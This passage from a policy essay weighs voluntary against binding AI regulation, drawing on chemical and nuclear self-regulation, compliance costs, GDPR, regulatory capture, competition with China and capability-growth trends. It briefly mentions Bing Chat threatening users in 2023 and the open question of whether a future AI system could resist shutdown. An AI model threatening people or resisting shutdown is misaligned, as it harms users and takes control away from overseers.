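OpenAI's disclosure is less impressive than it looks, because the company had little chance of keeping the attack secret once Hugging Face had announced it. A developer whose victim had noticed nothing would face a much harder choice about whether to disclose. A legal duty to disclose matters most in that case, but current state laws might not cover it.

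Reporting deadlines also do nothing about slow detection like OpenAI's, because the time limit starts when the developer learns of the incident. Unless the law also requires monitoring, a company that monitors its agents poorly will have less to report than a careful one.

### Lessons from chemicals and nuclear power

Some other industries have tried to regulate themselves for long enough that researchers can measure the results. After a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, chemical companies set up a programme called Responsible Care. The main American trade association made it a condition of membership in 1988. Members promised to follow codes on pollution, plant safety and emergency planning, but for many years nobody outside the industry checked whether they did, and the association did not expel companies that fell short.

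Using data on more than 3,000 American chemical facilities, Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that the programme's members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger compared members' plants with statistically similar plants owned by non-members, and estimated that taking part raised toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 percent. One explanation is that membership gave dirty companies a good reputation without requiring them to pollute less.

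But *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), by the same two researchers, found that the programme reduced accidents by roughly two-thirds. The difference fits Trout's argument that market forces do much less to prevent harm to outsiders. An explosion destroys the company's own plant and kills its workers, while much of the harm from pollution falls on the neighbours.

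Nuclear power is the best-known success. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include engineers from other companies, regularly inspect and grade every plant. Chief executives hear the results in front of one another at a private meeting, and poor grades can raise a plant's insurance costs. Emergency reactor shutdowns fell from several a year per reactor in the early 1980s to less than one by the late 1990s.

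Joseph Rees explains in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) why the nuclear companies took this seriously. Another serious accident anywhere could have turned the public against every reactor in the country, so each company had a stake in the others' safety. The federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, could also shut a plant down.

At the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, industry self-regulation had little effect until the government regulator stepped in. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's own oversight body, repeatedly criticised the plant's management during the 1980s, but the company did little in response. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's board a damning letter, and top executives left. The commission also tightened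 its own rules after Three Mile Island, so the industry's improvement was not all due to INPO.

As in the nuclear industry, a disaster caused by one AI company would probably bring restrictions on all of them. Under the accord, the companies have agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. But most American electricity companies had local monopolies when they founded INPO, so they could share safety information without helping a competitor. AI companies compete for the same customers and staff, and no American regulator can shut them down. An AI version of INPO could still provide useful inspections and shared expertise, but the nuclear record gives little reason to expect it to work without such a regulator.

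### The missing comparison

Nobody has observed the same AI companies under voluntary and binding rules in otherwise similar conditions. Wang and colleagues noted in 2025 that there was little evidence for comparing the two approaches, and not much has emerged yet from new laws. Researchers could compare companies' conduct before and after the EU began enforcement in August 2026, but models became much more capable over the same period, and the July attack and several lawsuits gave companies other reasons to change.

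The studies of Responsible Care could compare thousands of plants inside and outside the programme. There are only a few frontier developers, and nearly all the Western ones do business in both Europe and California, so there is no similar group exempt from those places' laws to compare them with. Chinese developers are a poor substitute because they answer to a different government with different rules.

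Some apparently voluntary progress may also be preparation for binding rules. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller safety frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. The Hugging Face attack, however, complicates the case against self-regulation. It happened more than six months after California's law took effect, so it counts against light transparency laws as well as voluntary promises.

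The absence of a catastrophe since 2023 is weak evidence that voluntary measures work. Even with a 5 percent chance of catastrophe each year, the chance of three years without one would be about 86 percent.

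## What regulation could cost

Binding rules can do damage of their own, so the gaps in voluntary commitments do not prove that such rules would be better. The break-even test counts this damage as C, the yearly cost of the rule. Staff time is the easiest part of C to estimate. Opponents of regulation worry more about products that never appear, rules that protect the largest companies, officials who abuse their power, and a lost lead over China.

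### Estimates of compliance costs

Forecasts of the EU AI Act's costs vary widely. According to *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the European Commission expected its draft of the Act to add 6 to 10 percent to the cost of developing a high-risk system, and the true figure could be higher. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites one estimate of up to 17 percent of a system's total cost, and another of up to €400,000 for some types of system.

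Nobody can check these forecasts yet, because the main duties for high-risk systems do not start until December 2027. The forecasts are also of little use for estimating the cost of regulating frontier models, which come under a different part of the Act. A €400,000 bill could bankrupt a startup that sells one hiring tool, but it is less than 1 percent of the cost of a $100 million training run.

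The most specific estimate for a frontier safety law comes from *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, 2025). Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute asked leading chatbots how many hours a developer would need to comply with an early, stricter version of the RAISE Act. Their answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. At $300 an hour, the highest figure comes to about $840,000. That is less than 0.2 percent of revenue for a developer earning $500 million a year, the threshold for the state laws' heavier duties.

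Asking chatbots is a weak way to estimate the law's cost. Rinehart thinks the wide range of answers shows that the cost is unpredictable, but it may only show that chatbots are bad at predicting it. Still, the true cost would have to be about 60 times the highest answer to reach a tenth of that developer's revenue.

The larger omission is the cost of delay. If a new model would bring its developer and users $10 billion a year of extra value, a 60-day wait for approval would cost them about $1.6 billion, almost 2,000 times as much as the paperwork. The objection about innovation is therefore much stronger against licensing than against a transparency law.

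Alex Bores, the state legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, answered critics by saying that most AI companies would not have to change much. If so, the law would cost them little, but it would also do little good at first. Its main benefit would come later, by stopping companies from dropping precautions when competition intensifies.

Laws that cover ordinary businesses cost far more in total. Rinehart (2025) again used chatbots in *The hidden price tag of California's AI oversight bill*, this time to estimate the cost of a bill on automated decisions, and got $2 million to $6 million per company over ten years. The bill's definitions were so broad that California's State Water Board warned they might cover Excel workbooks. Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, puts the cost of California's new privacy, cybersecurity and AI rules at nearly $16,000 a year for a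 small business. If 100,000 businesses each paid that much, the total would be $1.6 billion a year, whereas ten frontier developers paying $840,000 each would spend $8.4 million.

Rinehart (2025) warns in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* that AI rules could cost billions of dollars across the economy. That is plausible for broad laws on automated decisions, but it isn't a good reason to reject a law that covers only a few developers.

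### Evidence from Europe's privacy law

The best evidence on what a technology law costs once in force comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. It restricts how companies anywhere in the world use the personal data of people in the EU.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and the rate of new releases fell by 47 percent.

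Developers cannot reliably tell in advance which apps will succeed, so a rule that discourages new apps also prevents some successful ones. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as the number of new apps overall. The researchers estimated that the law would eventually reduce the benefit consumers got from apps by about a third. The estimate excludes any value people place on their privacy.

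Investment also fell. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018), in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, found that young European technology companies made fewer and smaller funding deals than American ones after the law took effect. Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, looked at deals in which Americans invested in European companies without a European partner. In industries that rely heavily on personal data, the number of these deals was 19 percent lower than trends in other industries and in the United States would suggest.

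These studies may overstate the damage. Johnson (2023), in *Economic research on privacy regulation*, notes that researchers struggle to find companies unaffected by the GDPR for comparison, because the law covered most of Europe at once and many foreign companies. If the law made an investor move $1 million from a European startup to an American one, for example, the gap between the two regions would grow by $2 million, even though Europe lost only $1 million. Johnson's review still finds that most studies report harm to companies, with more mixed results for innovation.

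The GDPR's effects on small companies are a poor guide to the effects of a law on frontier developers. *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (2022) found that profits fell by 8 percent on average among companies exposed to the GDPR, and by almost twice as much at small technology companies, while large technology companies were relatively unaffected. The GDPR also threatened advertising, which brought in about two-thirds of app revenue, whereas publishing a safety framework does not take away a developer's customers.

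A frontier law could still hurt smaller companies indirectly. Startups build products on frontier models, so delaying a model also delays those products. A developer just below the revenue limit might hesitate to grow past it, and investors might avoid a challenger that would soon face the heavier duties. A frontier law is unlikely to eliminate a third of all models, but there are so few frontier developers that discouraging even one new competitor could matter.

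### Sacks's charge of regulatory capture

Companies that ask for regulation may want it because it hurts their rivals. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council on science and technology, made this accusation when he called Amodei's November 2026 plan for legislation "regulatory capture". The plan includes outside audits and a waiting period between models. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) report his explanation that it imposes "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but that don't work for the many small custom models businesses use.

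Sacks is right that fixed costs weigh more heavily on smaller companies. A $5 million audit takes 0.05 percent of annual revenue from a company that earns $10 billion and 10 percent from one that earns $50 million. If both have to pay for it, the larger company gains an advantage even though its own costs have risen.

But the advantage depends on which companies the rule covers. In October, Sacks criticised a draft bill that would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and that he said Anthropic had written. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him as saying that some of its ideas "could be reasonable" for true frontier companies, but that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. In May, CSIS counted about six times as many models above that threshold as above the state laws' threshold of 10²⁶.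 A fixed threshold also covers more companies each year as computing gets cheaper. Lawmakers could address much of his objection with a revenue test or a threshold that rises over time.

A law that exempts every small company, though, will miss some dangerous models. This was one of Governor Newsom's reasons for vetoing SB 1047. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about small models, especially ones that people can download and strip of their safeguards.

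Sacks would rather rely on product liability than on government approval, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* reports that he thinks safety is up to the developers and that worry about AI is "becoming a panic". Liability would avoid most fixed costs, but it does little about harms too large for a company to pay for. Liability can also work alongside regulation. In the EU, stricter product liability rules start to apply on 9 December 2026, in addition to the AI Act.

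### Karpf's objection to letting company heads set the pace

Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, also objects to the industry's influence, but he wants firmer regulation that AI companies don't design. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) responds to the essay in which Amodei first called for a slowdown that September. Karpf believes Amodei's concern is genuine but secondary to his commercial ambitions, because Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. He also argues that Amodei supports only regulation that gives Anthropic an advantage, such as requiring every developer to adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already uses.

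Karpf's most useful criticism concerns embedded evaluators. If the company pays them what it pays its own staff, they depend on it for a very good income. If they earn a fifth of what the staff earn, they will probably want jobs there. He compares the arrangement to Enron's with its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which failed to stop the accounting fraud that brought Enron down in 2001. Banks also have government supervisors working in their offices, but those supervisors are backed by legal authority and the threat of large fines.

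Amodei (2026) had already acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that supporting regulation gets Anthropic accused of regulatory capture. His November plan meets part of Karpf's objection because it would create legal duties and let the government block training or release, but it doesn't settle who should write the details. A legislature could adopt Amodei's ideas but change the parts that most favour Anthropic. For example, it could charge developers a fee, have a public body pay evaluators with the money, and forbid evaluators from joining a company for several years after inspecting it.

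It's hard to judge Amodei's motives from the plan. A waiting period would slow Anthropic's own models, which counts against the idea that he wants only to burden rivals. But Karpf describes Anthropic as the company winning the race, and the leader may gain from a rule that slows everyone. Legislators can avoid the question of motive by judging each duty's effects as if a company they distrusted had proposed it.

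### Rules that are too weak

Capture can also produce rules that are too weak. A dominant company may prefer a weak law to no law, because a weak law calms the public and makes a stricter one less likely. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about capture in the United States. The experts worried mainly about missing or weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasizes some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen mentioned companies' influence over which issues policymakers discuss, and ten mentioned companies' influence over academic research.

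These interviews record expert opinion and do not measure how much companies changed any law. Studies of other industries come closer to measuring that influence. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) compared almost 1,700 public comments on more than 30 US federal rules with the final versions. Agencies tended to change their rules in the direction businesses asked for, but not in the direction other commenters asked for. Businesses may simply have sent better information, but an AI regulator would face the same imbalance.

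Regulatory capture would probably be worse in the AI industry. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that industries are especially prone to capture when the technology changes quickly, a few companies control most of the resources, and those companies know much more than the regulator. Officials who recognise their ignorance ask experts for help, and many of those experts work for the companies. The rules can then end up reflecting what the companies think is reasonable, even if nobody takes a bribe.

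The record in American states fits this account. CSIS found that the strictest state bills failed to gain support, while more modest ones that mirror what companies already do became law. A cautious legislator might also start with practices that companies have shown to be workable, so this doesn't prove capture. But the Illinois law, for example, looks more like the weak kind of capture than the kind Sacks describes, because it hardly burdens startups and lets large developers write their own frameworks.

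At worst, a law could require every developer to pay for an expensive audit that checks only whether the developer kept its own promises. Small companies would struggle to pay the fee, and a careless large company could easily pass.

Groups other than AI companies might also capture a regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that teachers, doctors, lawyers, media companies and others whose work AI threatens could press a central regulator for protection. It adds that large technology companies have often turned existing rules to their advantage instead of seeking new ones. This somewhat weakens the case against regulation, because companies can also capture existing bodies and laws.

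These pressures are already visible in Congress. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act in 2026. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed the draft.

### Favouritism and limits on speech

An official who can approve or block a model can use that power to favour friends and punish critics. In September 1972, while the Washington Post was reporting on the Watergate break-in, President Nixon told aides that the newspaper's owner would have trouble renewing its television licences. Some of his allies later took part in challenges to the licences of the company's two Florida stations. The company kept both, but only after an expensive legal fight. A frontier developer that needed a permit for every new model would be more exposed to such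 pressure than a broadcaster, because it releases models every few months.

Secret criteria make favouritism harder to detect. If Congress made the voluntary review in the June 2026 executive order compulsory and kept its benchmark classified, outsiders could not tell whether officials treated two similar models differently because of the models' abilities or their owners' politics.

A government that approves language models could also try to control what they say about history, religion and politics. Rules for aircraft or medicines mostly do not raise this danger. China's 2023 rules, for example, require generative AI services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". A democracy could do something milder, such as refusing a licence to a model that it considered biased.

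The American constitution gives some protection to people who publish software. In the 1990s the US government required people to get an export licence before publishing strong encryption software online. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that this requirement violated freedom of speech. The court later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. It remains unclear how far the same argument would protect someone who publishes a model's weights.

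The best safeguard is to limit what the regulator may consider. A law could let officials block a model only for specified dangers, such as expert help with biological weapons, and forbid them to consider the political views in its answers. It could also require officials to give written reasons and meet a deadline, and allow appeals to a court. A determined government could still invent a technical excuse, but a judge could at least compare it with the evidence.

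### Concentrated power

A licensing system could also give governments more power by reducing the number of companies they need to control. If only three developers hold permits, officials can easily put pressure on all of them. They might demand early access to hacking tools, user data or help with surveillance, and a company waiting for approval would find it hard to refuse. This strengthens Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that keeping powerful AI in a few hands creates risks of its own.

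Governments can use their power over AI companies even when no law regulates frontier models, as the June export control directive on two of Anthropic's models showed. Existing powers over exports, government contracts and national security give officials a lot of discretion and often let them keep their reasons secret. A statute with public criteria could restrain officials more than they are restrained now, if it limits those powers instead of just adding to them.

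It also matters who holds the new power. A body whose members serve fixed terms is harder for a president to use against an opponent than an office inside the White House. But an independent body is also harder for voters to influence, which weakens the argument that regulation gives the public a say. It may help to have one body test models and publish its findings and another decide what to do about them, so that neither could block a model on its own.

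### Mistakes by regulators

Honest officials can also get the technology wrong. To protect national security, the US government once limited the strength of encryption in exported software, so American companies built deliberately weak encryption into their products. The government loosened the limits around 2000, but in 2015 researchers discovered that many websites still accepted the weak encryption and that attackers could use it to break into supposedly secure connections.

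Rinehart's article on the RAISE Act makes a similar complaint about frontier safety laws. Rinehart argues that the early version of the act focused mainly on making the model itself safe, while developers were increasingly relying on external filters and live monitoring. Rinehart also questions why a developer whose model had passed an independent audit should have to meet a separate standard of reasonableness. The second point is less convincing, because an audit can confirm that a company followed its procedures even if the procedures were inadequate.

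A regulator with the power to block AI models can mistakenly approve a dangerous one or hold back a safe one. The public sees the victims of the first mistake but rarely notices people who suffer because a useful product came late, so officials have a reason to be too cautious.

Drug regulation shows both the benefits of regulation and its possible costs. In the early 1960s Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries. Congress responded in 1962 by requiring drug companies to prove that new medicines worked. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs fell by more than half after the law passed, and he concluded that it had cost patients more than it saved them. Other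 researchers objected that the decline had begun earlier and that many of the drugs that never reached the market might have been useless.

An AI regulator would find it harder than the FDA does to strike the right balance. A drug trial can measure how often patients recover or die, and a reviewer can compare the results with a long record of other drugs. Nobody has such a record for catastrophes caused by AI. Government pay would also make hiring difficult. Karpf mentions Anthropic advertisements for entry-level jobs that pay about $400,000. If the regulator borrows staff from AI companies instead, it becomes easier for them to capture.

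These problems affect the choice of rule. An agency that misreads an incident report has usually wasted some time, but one that wrongly blocks a model can cost its users billions of dollars. A new regulator could start with the power to demand information and gain the power to block models only after showing that it can interpret test results. That would reduce mistaken bans but leave the public less protected if a dangerous model appeared early.

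### The gap with China

Treasury Secretary Bessent and many others argue that China will take the lead if the United States slows its own companies. Their worry is partly economic and partly military. Amodei wants binding rules but shares some of this worry. He writes that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He wants to slow down while keeping limits on chip exports to China. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes the dispute over China and open source as a year-long disagreement between Amodei and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia.

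The best Chinese open-weight models are now close behind the best closed ones, which run only on their developers' own servers. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis to estimate the gap on 3 December. China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The gap is wider for hacking, at six to seven months in October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026).

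These estimates leave out models that companies have not released. VandeHei and Allen report that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic think their most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released. If so, the real American lead is larger than three months. The gap between released models could shrink because American companies are holding models back, even if Chinese progress does not speed up. But Chinese developers may have unreleased models too.

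### How a small gap weakens national rules

If foreign AI developers are close behind American ones, a national rule can protect people only briefly. Suppose that criminals with a new hacking ability would do $12 billion of damage a year, and that an American law keeps the ability from them until a foreign developer releases an open-weight model with the same ability. The law prevents $3 billion of damage if that takes three months, and $6.5 billion if it takes six and a half. American regulators could fine a website for hosting the foreign model, but they could not erase the copies that people had already downloaded.

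The months gained do more good if software companies learn of weaknesses during that time and fix them, which can reduce the damage even after the open-weight model arrives. The law would then need to require developers to warn defenders as well as withhold the model.

A national rule could also reduce America's lead over China. Amodei's plan would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. If this delayed every American model by the full wait and Chinese developers kept their pace, a three-month lead would nearly or completely disappear after one or two models. The real delay would probably be shorter, because researchers could use older models and do other work during the wait.

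Regulation that slows American companies might also slow Chinese ones. Developers that are behind can copy published methods and train their models on the answers of better ones, so they would have less to copy if American companies progressed more slowly. American export controls also limit China's supply of advanced chips. Nobody knows how quickly Chinese developers would progress without American models to follow, so the evidence doesn't show that a short delay would certainly give China the lead.

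The competition argument is weak against rules that barely slow developers down. A few thousand hours of paperwork will not decide a race between companies that spend billions of dollars. Chinese developers also have legal duties, although these focus more on a model's output than on whether it could cause a catastrophe. The argument is much stronger against a long American pause that China does not join.

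### Talks between the United States and China

A small gap between rival countries weakens national rules, but it can make an international agreement more attractive. A country five years ahead may think it can be careful and still win the race, but one that is three months ahead cannot count on that, and its rival cannot count on catching up safely. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team takes larger risks when its rival is close, so both teams gain more from a rule that binds them equally. China also has reason to fear its own open-weight models, since criminals can use them against Chinese banks and hospitals.

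Arms control offers a partial parallel. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit long-range missiles in 1972, after the Soviet Union had largely caught up. Each side could count the other's missile silos by satellite. Satellite images can also reveal a large data centre, but not whether the chips inside are training a forbidden model. This problem is worse when the gap between rivals is small, because a few months of secret work could put the cheating side ahead.

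In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In its account, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

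Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But according to Voice of America (2026), no written statement after the talks included that agreement. None of the announcements from these meetings limits what a company in either country may build or release.

An incident channel is still a sensible start. If an AI system attacked a Chinese power company from an American data centre, officials in Beijing might mistake it for an attack by the US government. A quick call could prevent a dangerous response without either side having to reveal how its models work. Because of the talks, opponents of national rules have less reason to assume that China will never cooperate, but there is no agreement yet for supporters to rely on.

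### Countries without a leading developer

For most countries, the risk of a strict rule is that developers will leave rather than comply. These countries have no frontier developer of their own, so they have no lead to lose. Suppose a country's special testing rule would cost a developer $20 million a year. A developer that makes $10 million a year there will probably withdraw its model, while one that makes $1 billion will comply.

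The EU can therefore demand far more than a small country can. Johnson's review notes that some companies applied their GDPR changes worldwide because it was cheaper to treat all customers the same way. This gave people outside Europe some of the law's benefits. A small country could get similar benefits for AI by accepting the EU's tests instead of inventing its own.

Britain is somewhere in between. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company. Ritchie and colleagues write that Britain lacks America's direct influence over the AI industry, the EU's power to shape markets, and China's economic weight. Britain's main successes have come through expertise and diplomacy. It hosted the first international AI safety summit in 2023, where the United States and China both signed a declaration. In November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a global pact based on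 the principle that humans must always control AI. VandeHei and Allen report that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the idea.

People in these countries would also suffer from a catastrophe that began in California or Shenzhen, but they have no vote in either place, so their governments have an especially strong interest in international rules. Until such rules exist, these governments can do more by fixing weak computer systems and preparing for pandemics than by licensing models that other countries build.

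### Which costs lawmakers can avoid

Careful drafting can avoid much of the damage that critics describe. Some of it would remain under any rule that a developer cannot decline.

| Cost | What depends on the rule's design | What comes with any binding rule |
|---|---|---|
| Lost innovation | Burdens on small companies, duplicate paperwork, long or open-ended delays | Some staff time and money, and some delay if the rule can stop a release |
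| Regulatory capture | Thresholds that catch startups, standards that companies write for themselves, evaluators whom companies pay | Lobbying, and some reliance on companies for information |
| Abuse and error | Secret criteria, power over political content, decisions without appeal | Some official discretion and some mistakes |
| Foreign competition | Duties that slow domestic companies without reducing a danger | No direct control over developers abroad |

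Lawmakers also have to choose between some of these drawbacks. Exempting small companies protects competition but lets through a larger number of dangerous models. Precise criteria give officials less room for favouritism and other abuses of power than flexible ones do, but they go out of date quickly. A regulator that keeps its distance from the industry is harder to capture but will know less about the models it has to judge.

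## Whether to legislate before the evidence is complete

Lawmakers could avoid more of these costs by waiting until they understand AI better, but by then AI may be harder to control. The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). The writer Evgeny Morozov quotes his summary in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012): "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". Once the need is apparent, "change has become expensive, difficult and time consuming".

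Croy (1996) explains Collingridge's example of the car in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the harm from leaded petrol. The harm is now well known, but changing how people use cars is much harder because whole cities depend on them.

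Collingridge thought prediction was hopeless and recommended decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and undo cheaply. This is close to the economists' argument for keeping options open. Croy objects that the ability to correct mistakes costs money, and that people who cannot predict any harm cannot know how much to spend on it. Nobody in 1908 would have known to monitor the air for exhaust fumes. He adds that people are seldom completely ignorant, because knowledge usually comes by degrees.

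Croy's last point fits AI well. A legislature can be late in regulating one AI danger and early in regulating another. By December 2026, testers had measured AI systems' hacking ability in some detail, but nobody knew whether a future system could resist being shut down.

### The case for waiting

A legislature that acts early may write rules for the wrong danger. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, had no separate rules for general-purpose models, and lawmakers had to add them during negotiations. In early 2025 the most alarming test results were in virology, but the clearest jump in 2026 was in hacking.

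In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that when a company fixes a list of safety requirements in advance, the ones that matter little can easily take up 95 percent of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list. Anthropic had this problem with its own safety framework. The 95 percent figure is presumably a guess, but the admission deserves weight because Amodei wants binding rules and has seen how such a list works in practice.

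A bad law is harder to remove than a bad company policy, which the company can rewrite itself. Auditors who earn their living from the law will defend it, as will large companies that have already paid to comply and don't mind if newcomers must pay too. Laws can still be corrected. The EU postponed its duties for high-risk systems before they took effect, but it had to pass a new regulation to do so.

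*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects statements from people who want stronger evidence before new regulation. Governor Newsom wrote in his veto of SB 1047 that regulation must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI, wants to keep existing rules until researchers understand AI's "marginal risk", the danger it adds beyond that of ordinary computer systems. In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers wrote that policies that commit a government heavily should address only risks that meet a high standard of evidence.

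### The case against demanding proof

Waiting makes sense only if good evidence will arrive before the harm does. Casper and colleagues doubt that it will, partly because AI companies hold much of it. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers also study what is easy to measure. And a run of successes can hide a serious danger, as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it was destroyed during launch in 1986.

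Some industries have also used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress that it should take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped run such a campaign, later wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay".

The tobacco comparison shows that a demand for proof can be dishonest, but it doesn't show that people who want more evidence about AI are wrong. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had reviewed thousands of studies and concluded that smoking caused lung cancer, whereas nobody has a comparable body of evidence on AI catastrophes.

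Early alarm can also be exaggerated. In the 1970s, biologists feared that moving genes between organisms might create dangerous microbes. The US National Institutes of Health imposed strict containment rules on the research it funded in 1976, then began to relax them in 1978 as the danger seemed smaller. The mistake did fairly little harm because the agency could change its rules without a new law.

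Casper and colleagues also criticise Bommasani's 2024 group for not disclosing that five of its 17 members had ties to AI companies, including a vice president at Meta. The group later added a note that some members had unlisted affiliations, without naming them. The group should have disclosed these ties to readers, but they don't refute its argument.

### How far the two sides disagree

The two sides are closer than this criticism suggests. Casper and colleagues separate "substantive" rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from "process" rules, which govern how they go about it. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule such as a ban, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce evidence. They list 15 measures, including registering models, documenting how to shut them down and protecting whistleblowers.

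Bommasani and a partly different group took a similar position in 2025. They wanted policymakers to encourage testing before release, require companies to disclose more about their safety practices, and monitor harms after release. They also wanted legal protection for outside researchers, whose work requires trying to defeat safeguards, which many companies' terms of service forbid. They too warned that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries had exploited scientific uncertainty.

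So both groups would gather information now, but they still differ over how much evidence a restriction needs. Casper and colleagues' distinction doesn't settle that, because a process rule can restrict a company too. For example, a compulsory outside assessment is a process rule, but it can delay a product for months if the developer must complete it before release.

One objection to information rules is that they lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work. The reply is reasonable, but a frightening report can also persuade policymakers to adopt a bad rule.

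### The arithmetic of delay

Laws take a long time to pass and take effect. California took almost two years to go from introducing SB 1047 in February 2024 to putting its replacement, SB 53, into effect. The EU took more than five years to go from the first draft of its AI Act to enforcing the rules for general-purpose models.

AI changes a lot in that time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that METR's "time horizon", the length of mostly software tasks that models complete half the time, now doubles about every 3.6 months. If it keeps doubling every d months, then after t months it will have grown by a factor of

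2^(t/d)

For a two-year delay, t/d is 24/3.6, or about 6.7 doublings, which means growth by a factor of about 100. The table also shows growth at METR's earlier doubling time of seven months.

| Delay | Growth if doubling takes 3.6 months | Growth if doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3 times | 2 times |
| 1 year | 10 times | 3 times |
| 2 years | 100 times | 11 times |
| 3 years | 1,000 times | 35 times |

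The best public models can now complete tasks of up to 27 hours. A hundredfold rise would take them to about 2,700 hours, more than a year of full-time work. A law that Congress began drafting today would then apply to models very different from any its drafters had seen.

Supporters and opponents of early legislation can both cite this result. It makes waiting look dangerous, but it also suggests that a detailed rule written today is less likely to suit the models it eventually covers. It supports starting early on things that take years to build, such as a competent agency, more clearly than it supports any particular safety test.

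### Why the trend may not hold

The doubling time seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. An error of that size would mean a two-year increase of between about 70 and 170 times.

The horizons are less certain, and a plausible systematic error could make them 2.3 times too high or too low. But at the current pace they grow that much in little more than four months, so such an error would shift the date at which models reach a given level by only about four months.

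A bigger problem is that past growth may not continue. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where it is easy to train models by rewarding correct answers because a computer can check them. METR's November update also included tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

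AI also does worse at real work than on such tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used internal data from OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of task that models complete 80 percent of the time. Estimates based on benchmark scores were 33 times as long as the estimate from OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one from Google's.

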